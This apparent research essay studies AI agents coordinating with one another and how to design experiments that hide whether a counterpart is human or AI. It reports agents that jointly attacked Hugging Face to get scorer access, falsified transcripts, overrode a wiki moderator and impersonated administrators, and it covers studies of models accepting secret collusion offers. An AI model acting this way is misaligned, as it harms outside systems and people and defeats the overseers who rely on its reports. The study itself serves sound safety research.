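Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent's stated reason for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it", which resembles the conformity to AI peers that Soffer and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

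In one case, the agents' discussion on the board protected a person. An agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact or social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

### The models involved and the limits of the investigation

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model" and did not intend to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a small contribution from other models. The incident is therefore mainly evidence about how copies of one model behave together. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that different models also cooperated, but both came from OpenAI.

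The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that the selected examples may make the coordination look more impressive than it was. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them, since other copies of it had taken part in the incident.

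The data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. As far as the investigators could detect, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the rest of the reported reasoning is paraphrased. The words "collective" and "swarm" appear in verbatim excerpts, but "altruistic" appears only in paraphrases, so it is weaker evidence of how the agents described their own motives.

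### Agents that named themselves on a public wiki

Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers describe a similar episode on the public internet in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, September 2026). Between May and early July, agents wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly on a German programming wiki that hardly anyone still used. They were working on timed web research tasks, and many had to answer questions other agents had already answered. At first they only posted lists of links. In mid-June they began to message each other, ask for answers and pool their results.

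The agents used more than 3,700 names. About half referred to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Many also contained words from the agent's task, and some contained what the agent believed was the current date. A name such as "OpenAIResearcher" doesn't show that the author is an AI, since an OpenAI employee could use it too. A reader would have had to infer that from the context, such as a post about the same timed questions.

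Such names are also easy to fake, like the tag in the example of selective helpers, so the researchers looked for other evidence of who ran the agents. They found that 98.5% of roughly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and that the agents abruptly stopped the day after visitors from OpenAI's network first viewed the wiki. OpenAI has since acknowledged this case, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, but they can't tell from the posts whose agents wrote them, and they have not traced most of the activity to any company.

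The agents also came into conflict with a human moderator, who thought their pages were spam. Gulf News reports that the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Nine times, agents replaced the wiki's front page with their own links and the moderator restored it. When one agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, it warned the others and made a backup with a name near the end of the alphabet. In the warning, it described a "cleanup/deletion sweep" and did not mention a person, so it may have believed the deletions were automatic.

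Some agents also tried to impersonate the site's administrators to get around a restriction, but collusion.wiki contains no evidence that agents lied to each other about being AIs.

All of this comes from public logs. Von Arx and colleagues could not read the agents' reasoning, so they can't say whether any agent considered who had written a post, or cared about anything except the answer. They believe different agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI also calls the two incidents unrelated.

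### From finding each other to favouring each other

Both incidents count as AI-only coordination, because the agents worked together in ways that harmed people outside the group. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a volunteer moderator spent days clearing up after them. The four steps from recognition to coordination help to answer the separate question of whether the agents formed an AI in-group.

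The agents needed only modest *ability*. An agent that failed every authorship test could still have read a message about its own benchmark and concluded that another agent had written it. The July incident is also strong evidence of *unprompted use*, which the authorship tests could not provide. Nobody asked the agents to look for others, but they did, and their reasoning shows that they acted on what they found. On the wiki, only the posts suggest unprompted use.

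Neither incident offers the comparison needed to show *different treatment* of AIs and humans. Agents shared a great deal with other agents, but no human with the same task was also asking for help. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find useful information there, and they might have attacked a system run entirely by AIs for the same reason.

As for *expectation*, Wijk and colleagues found only a few agents that explicitly traded favours. Many others helped when their own runs were about to end and nobody could repay them, so their cooperation can't have depended on getting something back.

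### A shared goal, a trained habit or an in-group

The agents had good reasons to cooperate even if it made no difference to them whether the others were AIs. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

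| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Open-ended exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours | 21 |

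The first two motives were also the main ones for about 90% of the agents, so helping others was the main motive for at most about 10%.

Incentives pointed the same way. In the bargaining game, every point one player gains is a point the others can't have. On the board, a general way to cheat would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and the finder usually lost nothing by sharing it. The wiki agents were in a similar position, since an answer is just as useful after someone else has copied it. People in the same situation would probably share too.

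But shared incentives don't explain why some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task, only to produce information for the others. Many of these agents believed that they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose. Others hesitated, and their peers pressured them. One agent that still had a large budget objected that it would forfeit its chance of success, but after more urging it called the sacrifice "rational" because its own prospects were already close to zero.

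Training may account for this willingness to help. According to Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to work towards shared goals. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown called the new behaviour very difficult to train, which suggests that greater capability alone does not produce it.

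A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they followed each other's requests. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, because the origins of the behaviour were outside their remit, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the internal model. The investigators also mention that agents from other companies have improvised message boards, so OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation unless those companies train their models similarly.

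Even if training is the cause, the result could still be an AI in-group, depending on what the agents learned to respond to. If they learned to help anyone who shares their objective, they would also help a human who posted on the board, but if their training partners were always AIs, they might have learned to help AIs instead. The partners that shared an objective were agents both in the training Brown describes and on the board, so we can't tell from the incident which of the two the models learned.

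One agent's behaviour counts against the idea that AIs are unconditionally loyal to each other. It came across the attack on Hugging Face, correctly suspected that another agent was behind it, judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it.

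## Designing games that hide who the counterpart is

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could assume that other agents had written the messages on their board, because hardly anyone else could reach it. To test how agents treat AIs and humans when they are not told which is which, an experimenter must remove this kind of context as well as the labels. Any remaining information about identity is leakage. Leakage can let an agent identify a counterpart that the experimenter believes is hidden. It can also affect an agent that has not identified anyone, for example if the agent prefers the way an AI words its offers.

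### What remains when the label is gone

Style is the most obvious clue to a counterpart's identity. The best models of late 2026 can correctly attribute nearly every text of several hundred words to the large developer whose model wrote it, so removing the names from such texts hides very little.

Response time can also reveal who the counterpart is. In the bargaining game, an agent might reply within 2 seconds and a person after 20. Players can notice the difference from timestamps or from the order in which messages arrive. The experimenter can hide it by collecting all the messages and releasing them together in random order. But players then can't race to make the first offer, which may be part of the behaviour under study.

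Moves also reveal whether a player is a human or an AI, even if the players exchange no words. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another person. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games, and when cooperation with it broke down, the human had almost always defected first. A player who defects first is therefore more likely to be human.

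Finally, an agent that isn't told whether its counterpart is a human or an AI may still assume one or the other. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested may have taken unlabelled peers for humans. If an agent assumes that every unlabelled counterpart is human, a game without labels measures how it treats supposed humans, not how it behaves when it is unsure. To avoid this, the experimenter can truthfully tell every agent that a coin toss decided whether each counterpart would be a human or an AI. But this draws attention to identity, so the game no longer tests whether agents would consider it unprompted. It makes sense to run some games with the statement and some without, and to wait until after the last move to ask agents what they thought their counterparts were.

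### A cue that people did not use

Leakage doesn't always affect behaviour. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied this with 675 people in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returned however many it had decided on beforehand. Before deciding, the selector could send each candidate a question. In some groups, half the candidates were GPT-4o bots, and the participants didn't know this.

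The bots were better partners, returning 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates. They were also easy to spot because their messages averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people's, even though the bots were told to write at most one sentence. A selector who always chose the longer message would have done well. Yet selectors chose a human in 53% of their investments, which is not significantly different from half. By the last round, they expected humans to return 13.7 points, but humans actually returned 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors had attributed the bots' higher returns to people.

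In a second experiment, some groups saw an icon that showed whether each candidate was a human or a bot. Selectors chose humans in 59% of investments in the first two rounds, but in only 42% in the last five of the ten rounds. Whether the experiment found a bias against bots or a preference for them would therefore have depended on how many rounds it ran. Experiments with agents that remember earlier rounds could have the same problem, so researchers should report the first round separately.

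Language models may notice different cues than people do. An experimenter therefore has to measure how well the agents in the game identify their counterparts, rather than infer it from the presence of a cue.

### Moves without free text

The surest way to hide a player's writing style is to allow no writing. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players moved around a triangular grid in which each cell stood for one way to divide the 12 points. They could communicate only by choosing cells, so offers had no wording that could reveal who made them, although players could still see when others moved.

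Godazgar and colleagues also recorded each player's first proposal in every round. When players faced one opponent labelled "Human" and one labelled "AI", they first offered between 3.2 and 3.3 points to the "Human" and between 2.4 and 2.6 to the "AI". The first proposal of a game is especially useful in a hidden design because the player making it has not yet seen how anyone else plays.

Removing text has a major drawback, because conversation changes how people cooperate. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the 234 participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat, 84% when they chatted once before each game, and 85% when they chatted before every round. If an AI in-group formed through promises and agreements, it might never appear in a game without words.

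A fixed menu of messages, such as "I propose six points each" or "I accept", may be a good compromise because it lets players make offers and promises without revealing their writing style. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines. The choice of message could still be a cue to who the player is, but a much weaker one than free text.

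The same study shows the risk of relying on average cooperation. When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with a person, and this gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the last three games. Their strategies differed much more. With a human partner, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, and 15% cooperated unconditionally. With GPT-5.2, the estimates were 0% and 40%. These estimates are rough because the two strategies look the same until somebody defects, and few players did. Still, identity can change how a player would respond to a defection while hardly changing how often the player cooperates.

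### Rewriting by a third model

If a game needs free text, another model can rewrite every message before the other players see it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much identifying information survives such rewriting. They trained classifiers to identify which of eight models from different families wrote an answer, a task where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They then altered the answers in several ways.

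| Version of the answers | Correct attributions |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| First and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased by a model | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 55.9% |

Even after the strongest treatment, full answers contained a good deal of identifying information, but shorter texts contained much less. With only 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text, accuracy was about 22% for the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% for the end. Accuracy also depended on the task. On unaltered text, classifiers trained on other sets of prompts were 95.3% accurate for arguments and advice but 35.9% accurate when models had to rewrite a given text, which leaves less room for individual habits. A short bargaining offer probably leaves even less room.

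An agent without the classifiers' labelled examples would usually do worse, though telling an AI from a human may be easier than telling one model from another.

Small edits can weaken self-recognition. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their reasoning. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The researchers focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. In these pairs, judges that recognised an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

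A separate model then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and more likely to choose the correct answer. The same edits had much less effect when made to another model's answer, so lower quality can't be the main explanation. People who compared 500 pairs of original and edited answers also rated them equal in quality.

Mahbub and Feng expected a stronger treatment to work even better. They had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style, but self-recognition and self-preference rose. With little difference in style left, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. An agent in a game might likewise recognise a copy by its reasoning, for example if both always defend an even split as efficient.

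The bias may have been smaller to begin with, because judges' unreliable verdicts on hard questions can inflate measurements of it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that correcting for this reduced the measured self-preference of Qwen 2.5 7B on one set of mathematics problems from 46.6% to 18.9%. Unreliable verdicts don't easily explain the effect of the synonyms, because those comparisons used the same judges and questions before and after the edit.

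If a game includes humans, the rewriting model has to process every player's messages, or the rewriting itself would become an identity cue. But people's messages will then sound AI-written, and an agent may conclude that all its counterparts are AIs. Desai and colleagues also found that new wording doesn't always hide whose ideas a text contains, though the texts they studied were far longer than a bargaining offer. The experimenter also has to check that the rewriting doesn't change what players offer or accept, for example by turning "I might take five" into "I accept five".

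### Matched scripted play

A script can make a counterpart play the same way whatever its supposed identity. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) used this method in a public goods game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Each group had three people and a computer program, which was labelled on screen as either a human or an AI. Players received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds. The program always contributed all its tokens, always contributed none, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

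The label made no detectable difference to what the 236 participants contributed. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction, although they had not planned this test in advance. Participants responded mainly to how much the group had contributed in the previous round.

The two games gave people different opportunities to discriminate, which may explain why this result differs from the 18% penalty for "AI" players in the bargaining experiment. In the public goods game, a contribution benefits everyone equally, so nobody can withhold it from the AI alone. Players also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how the AI had behaved, and Mutzner and colleagues suggest that this may be why the label had no effect. Reporting only totals would be a good way to stop an agent from identifying its counterparts by their moves, but it could also keep favouritism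 among AIs from appearing. Finding no difference in such a game would therefore be weak evidence about how the agents treat individuals.

If a script gives the "human" and the "AI" identical moves, an agent has no difference in play to recognise, so the game can't test recognition any more than a label can. A scripted game also can't include a real negotiation, though an experimenter could replay a real player's recorded moves under each label.

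### Crossing true and stated identity

An experimenter can separate the effect of what players are told about a counterpart from the effect of how it plays by varying the two independently. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues did this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played against a person and the rest against a bot that used a learning algorithm. In each group, roughly half were told correctly whether their partner was a person or a bot, and the others were told the opposite.

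Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, regardless of what they had been told about their partner. The bots did better because they kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between people declined over time. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less with partners they believed to be bots. Bots therefore did better than real humans when they were labelled as human, but lost this advantage when they were labelled as bots. If the researchers had used only true labels, these opposite effects would have largely cancelled out, and the partner's identity might have seemed unimportant.

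The label had no significant effect in the first round but did in the second and third. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 other participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

Experiments on AI agents could usefully add a third group that receives no label. Comparing the two labelled groups would show how much a belief about the counterpart changes behaviour, and the unlabelled group would show how much of that effect remains when agents have to work out the counterpart's identity themselves. The experimenter should state each label only once, since Claude Sonnet 4 became suspicious when its own name kept coming up.

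False labels work only if players believe them. After the bargaining experiment, 9.2% of participants said they had doubted that the opponents labelled "AI" were AI systems. In the public goods experiment, 18.6% had doubted that the group was exactly as described, though excluding them did not change the findings. AI agents could be harder to mislead. A model that easily recognises AI prose may discount the label "human" on a message that sounds AI-written, and the experimenter would then underestimate the effect of believing that the counterpart is human.

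Hiding the counterpart's identity from human participants also raises the question of consent. Godazgar and colleagues told everyone afterwards that all the players had been human. Outside the laboratory, a bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing what it is. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore argue that people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand, and compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. They concede that hiding bots is harder to justify than blind hiring. In Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum says people should at least be able to find out afterwards.

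### How much difference leakage can produce

None of these methods removes every cue, so it helps to calculate how large an effect the remaining cues could have. Suppose half of an agent's counterparts are humans and half are AIs, and the agent correctly identifies which kind it faces with probability *a*. It cooperates with probability *p*ₐ if it believes the counterpart is an AI and *p*ₕ if it believes the counterpart is human, and *D* is the difference between these two probabilities.

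When the counterpart really is an AI, the agent holds the correct belief with probability *a* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *a*. With a human counterpart, the two beliefs swap places. The difference in cooperation between real AIs and real humans is therefore

$$\big[a\,p_a + (1-a)\,p_h\big] - \big[(1-a)\,p_a + a\,p_h\big] = (2a-1)D$$

If the agent identifies its counterpart correctly 60% of the time and its belief about the counterpart shifts cooperation by 10 percentage points, leakage can produce a difference of only 2 points. Recognition could explain a 9-point difference only if the agent were right 95% of the time, so a difference that large probably has another cause, such as a preference for model-written prose or a response to how the counterparts play.

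The experimenter can estimate *D* from a labelled version of the game, and *a* from the guesses agents make after the last move. Both estimates are uncertain. With 400 guesses, an observed accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 55% to 65%, so the leakage could plausibly be from 1 to 3 points.

The formula assumes that the agent mistakes AIs for humans as often as it mistakes humans for AIs. If it doesn't, the formula still holds provided that the experimenter measured *a* on equal numbers of AIs and humans. The formula also assumes that a guess has the same effect as a label, although an agent that is only 60% sure may adjust its behaviour less. Finally, it assumes that identity affects behaviour only through what the agent believes. If humans defect more often and the agent retaliates, the difference will be larger even though the agent hasn't recognised anyone.

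The formula also assumes, less obviously, that accuracy and sensitivity to identity are unrelated. Suppose that in half the games the agent always identifies its counterpart and shifts its cooperation by 20 points, while in the other half it guesses at random and ignores identity. On average, *a* is 75% and *D* is 10 points, so the formula predicts a difference of 5 points, but the real difference is 10. The experimenter can avoid this error by applying the formula separately to each model and each kind of game, then averaging the results.

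Agents might also detect more than they report, since a text's familiarity can affect a model's predictions even when the model can't identify the text if asked. One way to check is to train a classifier to identify the counterpart from the game's messages. If even the classifier is right only 60% of the time, unreported recognition of style is unlikely to explain a difference of 9 points.

### A game with an outsider

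A difference in how agents treat AI and human partners still wouldn't show that they are willing to harm humans to benefit each other. A hypothetical three-party game could test this. An agent chooses between two actions, X and Y, for itself and a partner. X gives each of them 2 points but takes 3 from an outsider, while Y gives each of them 1 point and takes nothing from the outsider. Choosing X over Y gains the pair 2 points in total but loses the outsider 3, so an agent that cares equally about everyone will choose Y. A purely selfish agent will choose X whoever the others are.

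The partner and the outsider can each be an AI or a human, which makes four combinations, or cells. Suppose the experimenter labels everyone truthfully, runs each cell 400 times and gets these results.

| Partner | Outsider | Agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Human | 40% |
| AI | AI | 25% |
| Human | Human | 22% |
| Human | AI | 20% |

With an AI partner, the agent chooses X 15 points more often when the outsider is human. With a human partner, the corresponding difference is only 2 points. The contrast between them is

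$$(40-25)-(22-20) = 13 \text{ points}$$

If all the runs are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60+0.25\times0.75+0.22\times0.78+0.20\times0.80}{400}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 points. The contrast is about three times as large, which would be strong evidence that it isn't chance.

The contrast alone isn't enough to identify a motive. The next table shows invented results for agents with five different dispositions. Each of the four middle columns gives the partner first and the outsider second.

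| Disposition | AI, human | AI, AI | Human, human | Human, AI | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with AIs against humans | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| Favours AI partners, whoever the outsider is | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Cares less about human outsiders, whoever the partner is | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| Protects human outsiders | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Sides with its partner against anyone of a different kind | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40 |

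The last disposition produces the largest contrast, but an agent with it would also help a human at an AI's expense. The cell with a human partner and an AI outsider therefore distinguishes it from siding with AIs. In the first set of results, the agent chose X least often in that cell, so siding with AIs would fit those results better.

Only one party makes a choice in this game, for two reasons. A partner with no move can't return a favour, so the agent has no reason to expect one. A joint decision can also look like loyalty when it isn't. In the bargaining experiment, "Human" players who faced one opponent with each label made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the other "Human", while "AI" players in the same position made 52.8% of theirs with the "Human". Players didn't know their own labels, so this difference isn't good evidence of solidarity among humans. Players labelled "AI" also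 made better opening offers to "Human" opponents, and if everyone prefers partners labelled "Human", two players with that label will often end up together.

After the labelled version, the experimenter can hide the identities and, for instance, let the three parties exchange a few messages before the choice. The agent then has to identify both the partner and the outsider. If its errors about the two are independent, the contrast is multiplied by (2*a* − 1)². The table compares this with the effect in a game with one counterpart, where *D* is 10 points.

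| Accuracy of identification | Difference with one counterpart | Contrast with a partner and an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 75% | 5 points | 3.3 points |
| 90% | 8 points | 8.3 points |
| 100% | 10 points | 13 points |

If guesses about the counterpart's identity are 60% accurate, even a real AI in-group effect would be practically undetectable when identities are hidden, because the experiment, with 400 runs per cell, couldn't distinguish a half-point difference from zero. A 13-point contrast in the hidden game would therefore have to come from something other than correct guesses.

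### Agents offered a secret alliance

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested agents' willingness to harm other players in two four-player games played only by AIs. One was a bluffing card game, and in the other, players gathered apples and could clean a shared river to keep the apples growing. The researchers offered agents a secret advantage to share with one other player, either a private channel between the two or strategic hints for both. The standard offer described this advantage as unfair to the others. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the alliance formed only if the partner agreed.

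Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of these offers. Once small open-weight models had the private channel in the card game, the rate at which alliance members challenged other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In about three quarters of their messages, they promised not to challenge each other.

This corresponds to only one cell of the three-party game, where both the partner and the outsider are AIs. It shows that many models will accept an unfair advantage over other AIs, so an AI agent that harms a human outsider may have no particular motive against humans. Without cells that include humans, researchers can't calculate the contrast that would point to an AI in-group.

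Adding human players to the standard offer wouldn't help much either. A model that already accepts every offer when the outsiders are AIs can't accept more often when they are human. An experimenter looking for a difference needs a choice that agents make only some of the time, like X in the invented game.

The wording of the offer strongly affected whether models accepted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B refused every offer described as unfair. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same private channel neutrally, Claude always accepted it and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. When the offer instead raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to 16% or less. So an agent that refuses to harm a human in one version of the three-party game might not refuse in another.

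The researchers also offered tools that were fair and available to everyone. Qwen accepted all of these, so it had apparently refused the earlier tools because they were unfair. Claude refused the fair tools as well, so its refusals are harder to interpret. The three-party game could include a similar control in which X doesn't harm the outsider. An agent that still avoided X wouldn't be doing so to protect the outsider.

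Some models were very selective about partners. When GPT-4.1 accepted an offer of hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. The list of possible partners was in random order, so position on the list can't explain this preference. Claude refused every invitation, and few of these alliances formed. Counting only completed alliances would have missed how often GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 tried to form one.

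### Why 400 runs may not be 400 observations

The standard error of 4.4 points assumes that all 1,600 runs of the three-party game are independent. Runs of one model usually aren't, because they share weights and often a prompt. Each of the four smallest models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted all 500 offers of each tool. Those 500 answers are mostly repeats of one model's response to one prompt. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that decisions tend to be fixed within a prompt but vary when the wording changes.

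Experimenters face a similar problem with people who play together. Jiang and colleagues had 15 groups in each condition and treated each group as a single observation, because its members influenced one another. With language models, the shared influence is often the prompt. In Żatuchin's study, which counted cells instead of choices, it was the shared writer and selector.

If the experimenter used only one wording, a contrast of 13 points could be a quirk of that wording. A better design would use, say, 20 wordings and run each one 20 times in every cell, which again makes 400 runs per cell. The experimenter would then calculate a contrast for each wording and treat the 20 contrasts as the observations. Because each wording appears in all four cells, anything that makes the agent choose X more often equally in all four cancels out.

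Even if every wording had the same true effect, chance would give the 20 contrasts a standard deviation of about 19 points. Dividing by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 4.4 points, the same as before. A standard deviation of 40 points would mean that the wordings really differ in their effects. The standard error would then be 8.9 points, and an average contrast of 13 points could easily be due to chance.

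Testing more wordings makes the result more reliable for the model tested, but doesn't show whether it holds for other models. To find that out, the experimenter has to repeat the game with models from several developers. Models from the same family provide less evidence because they share much of their training and may respond to a prompt in the same way.
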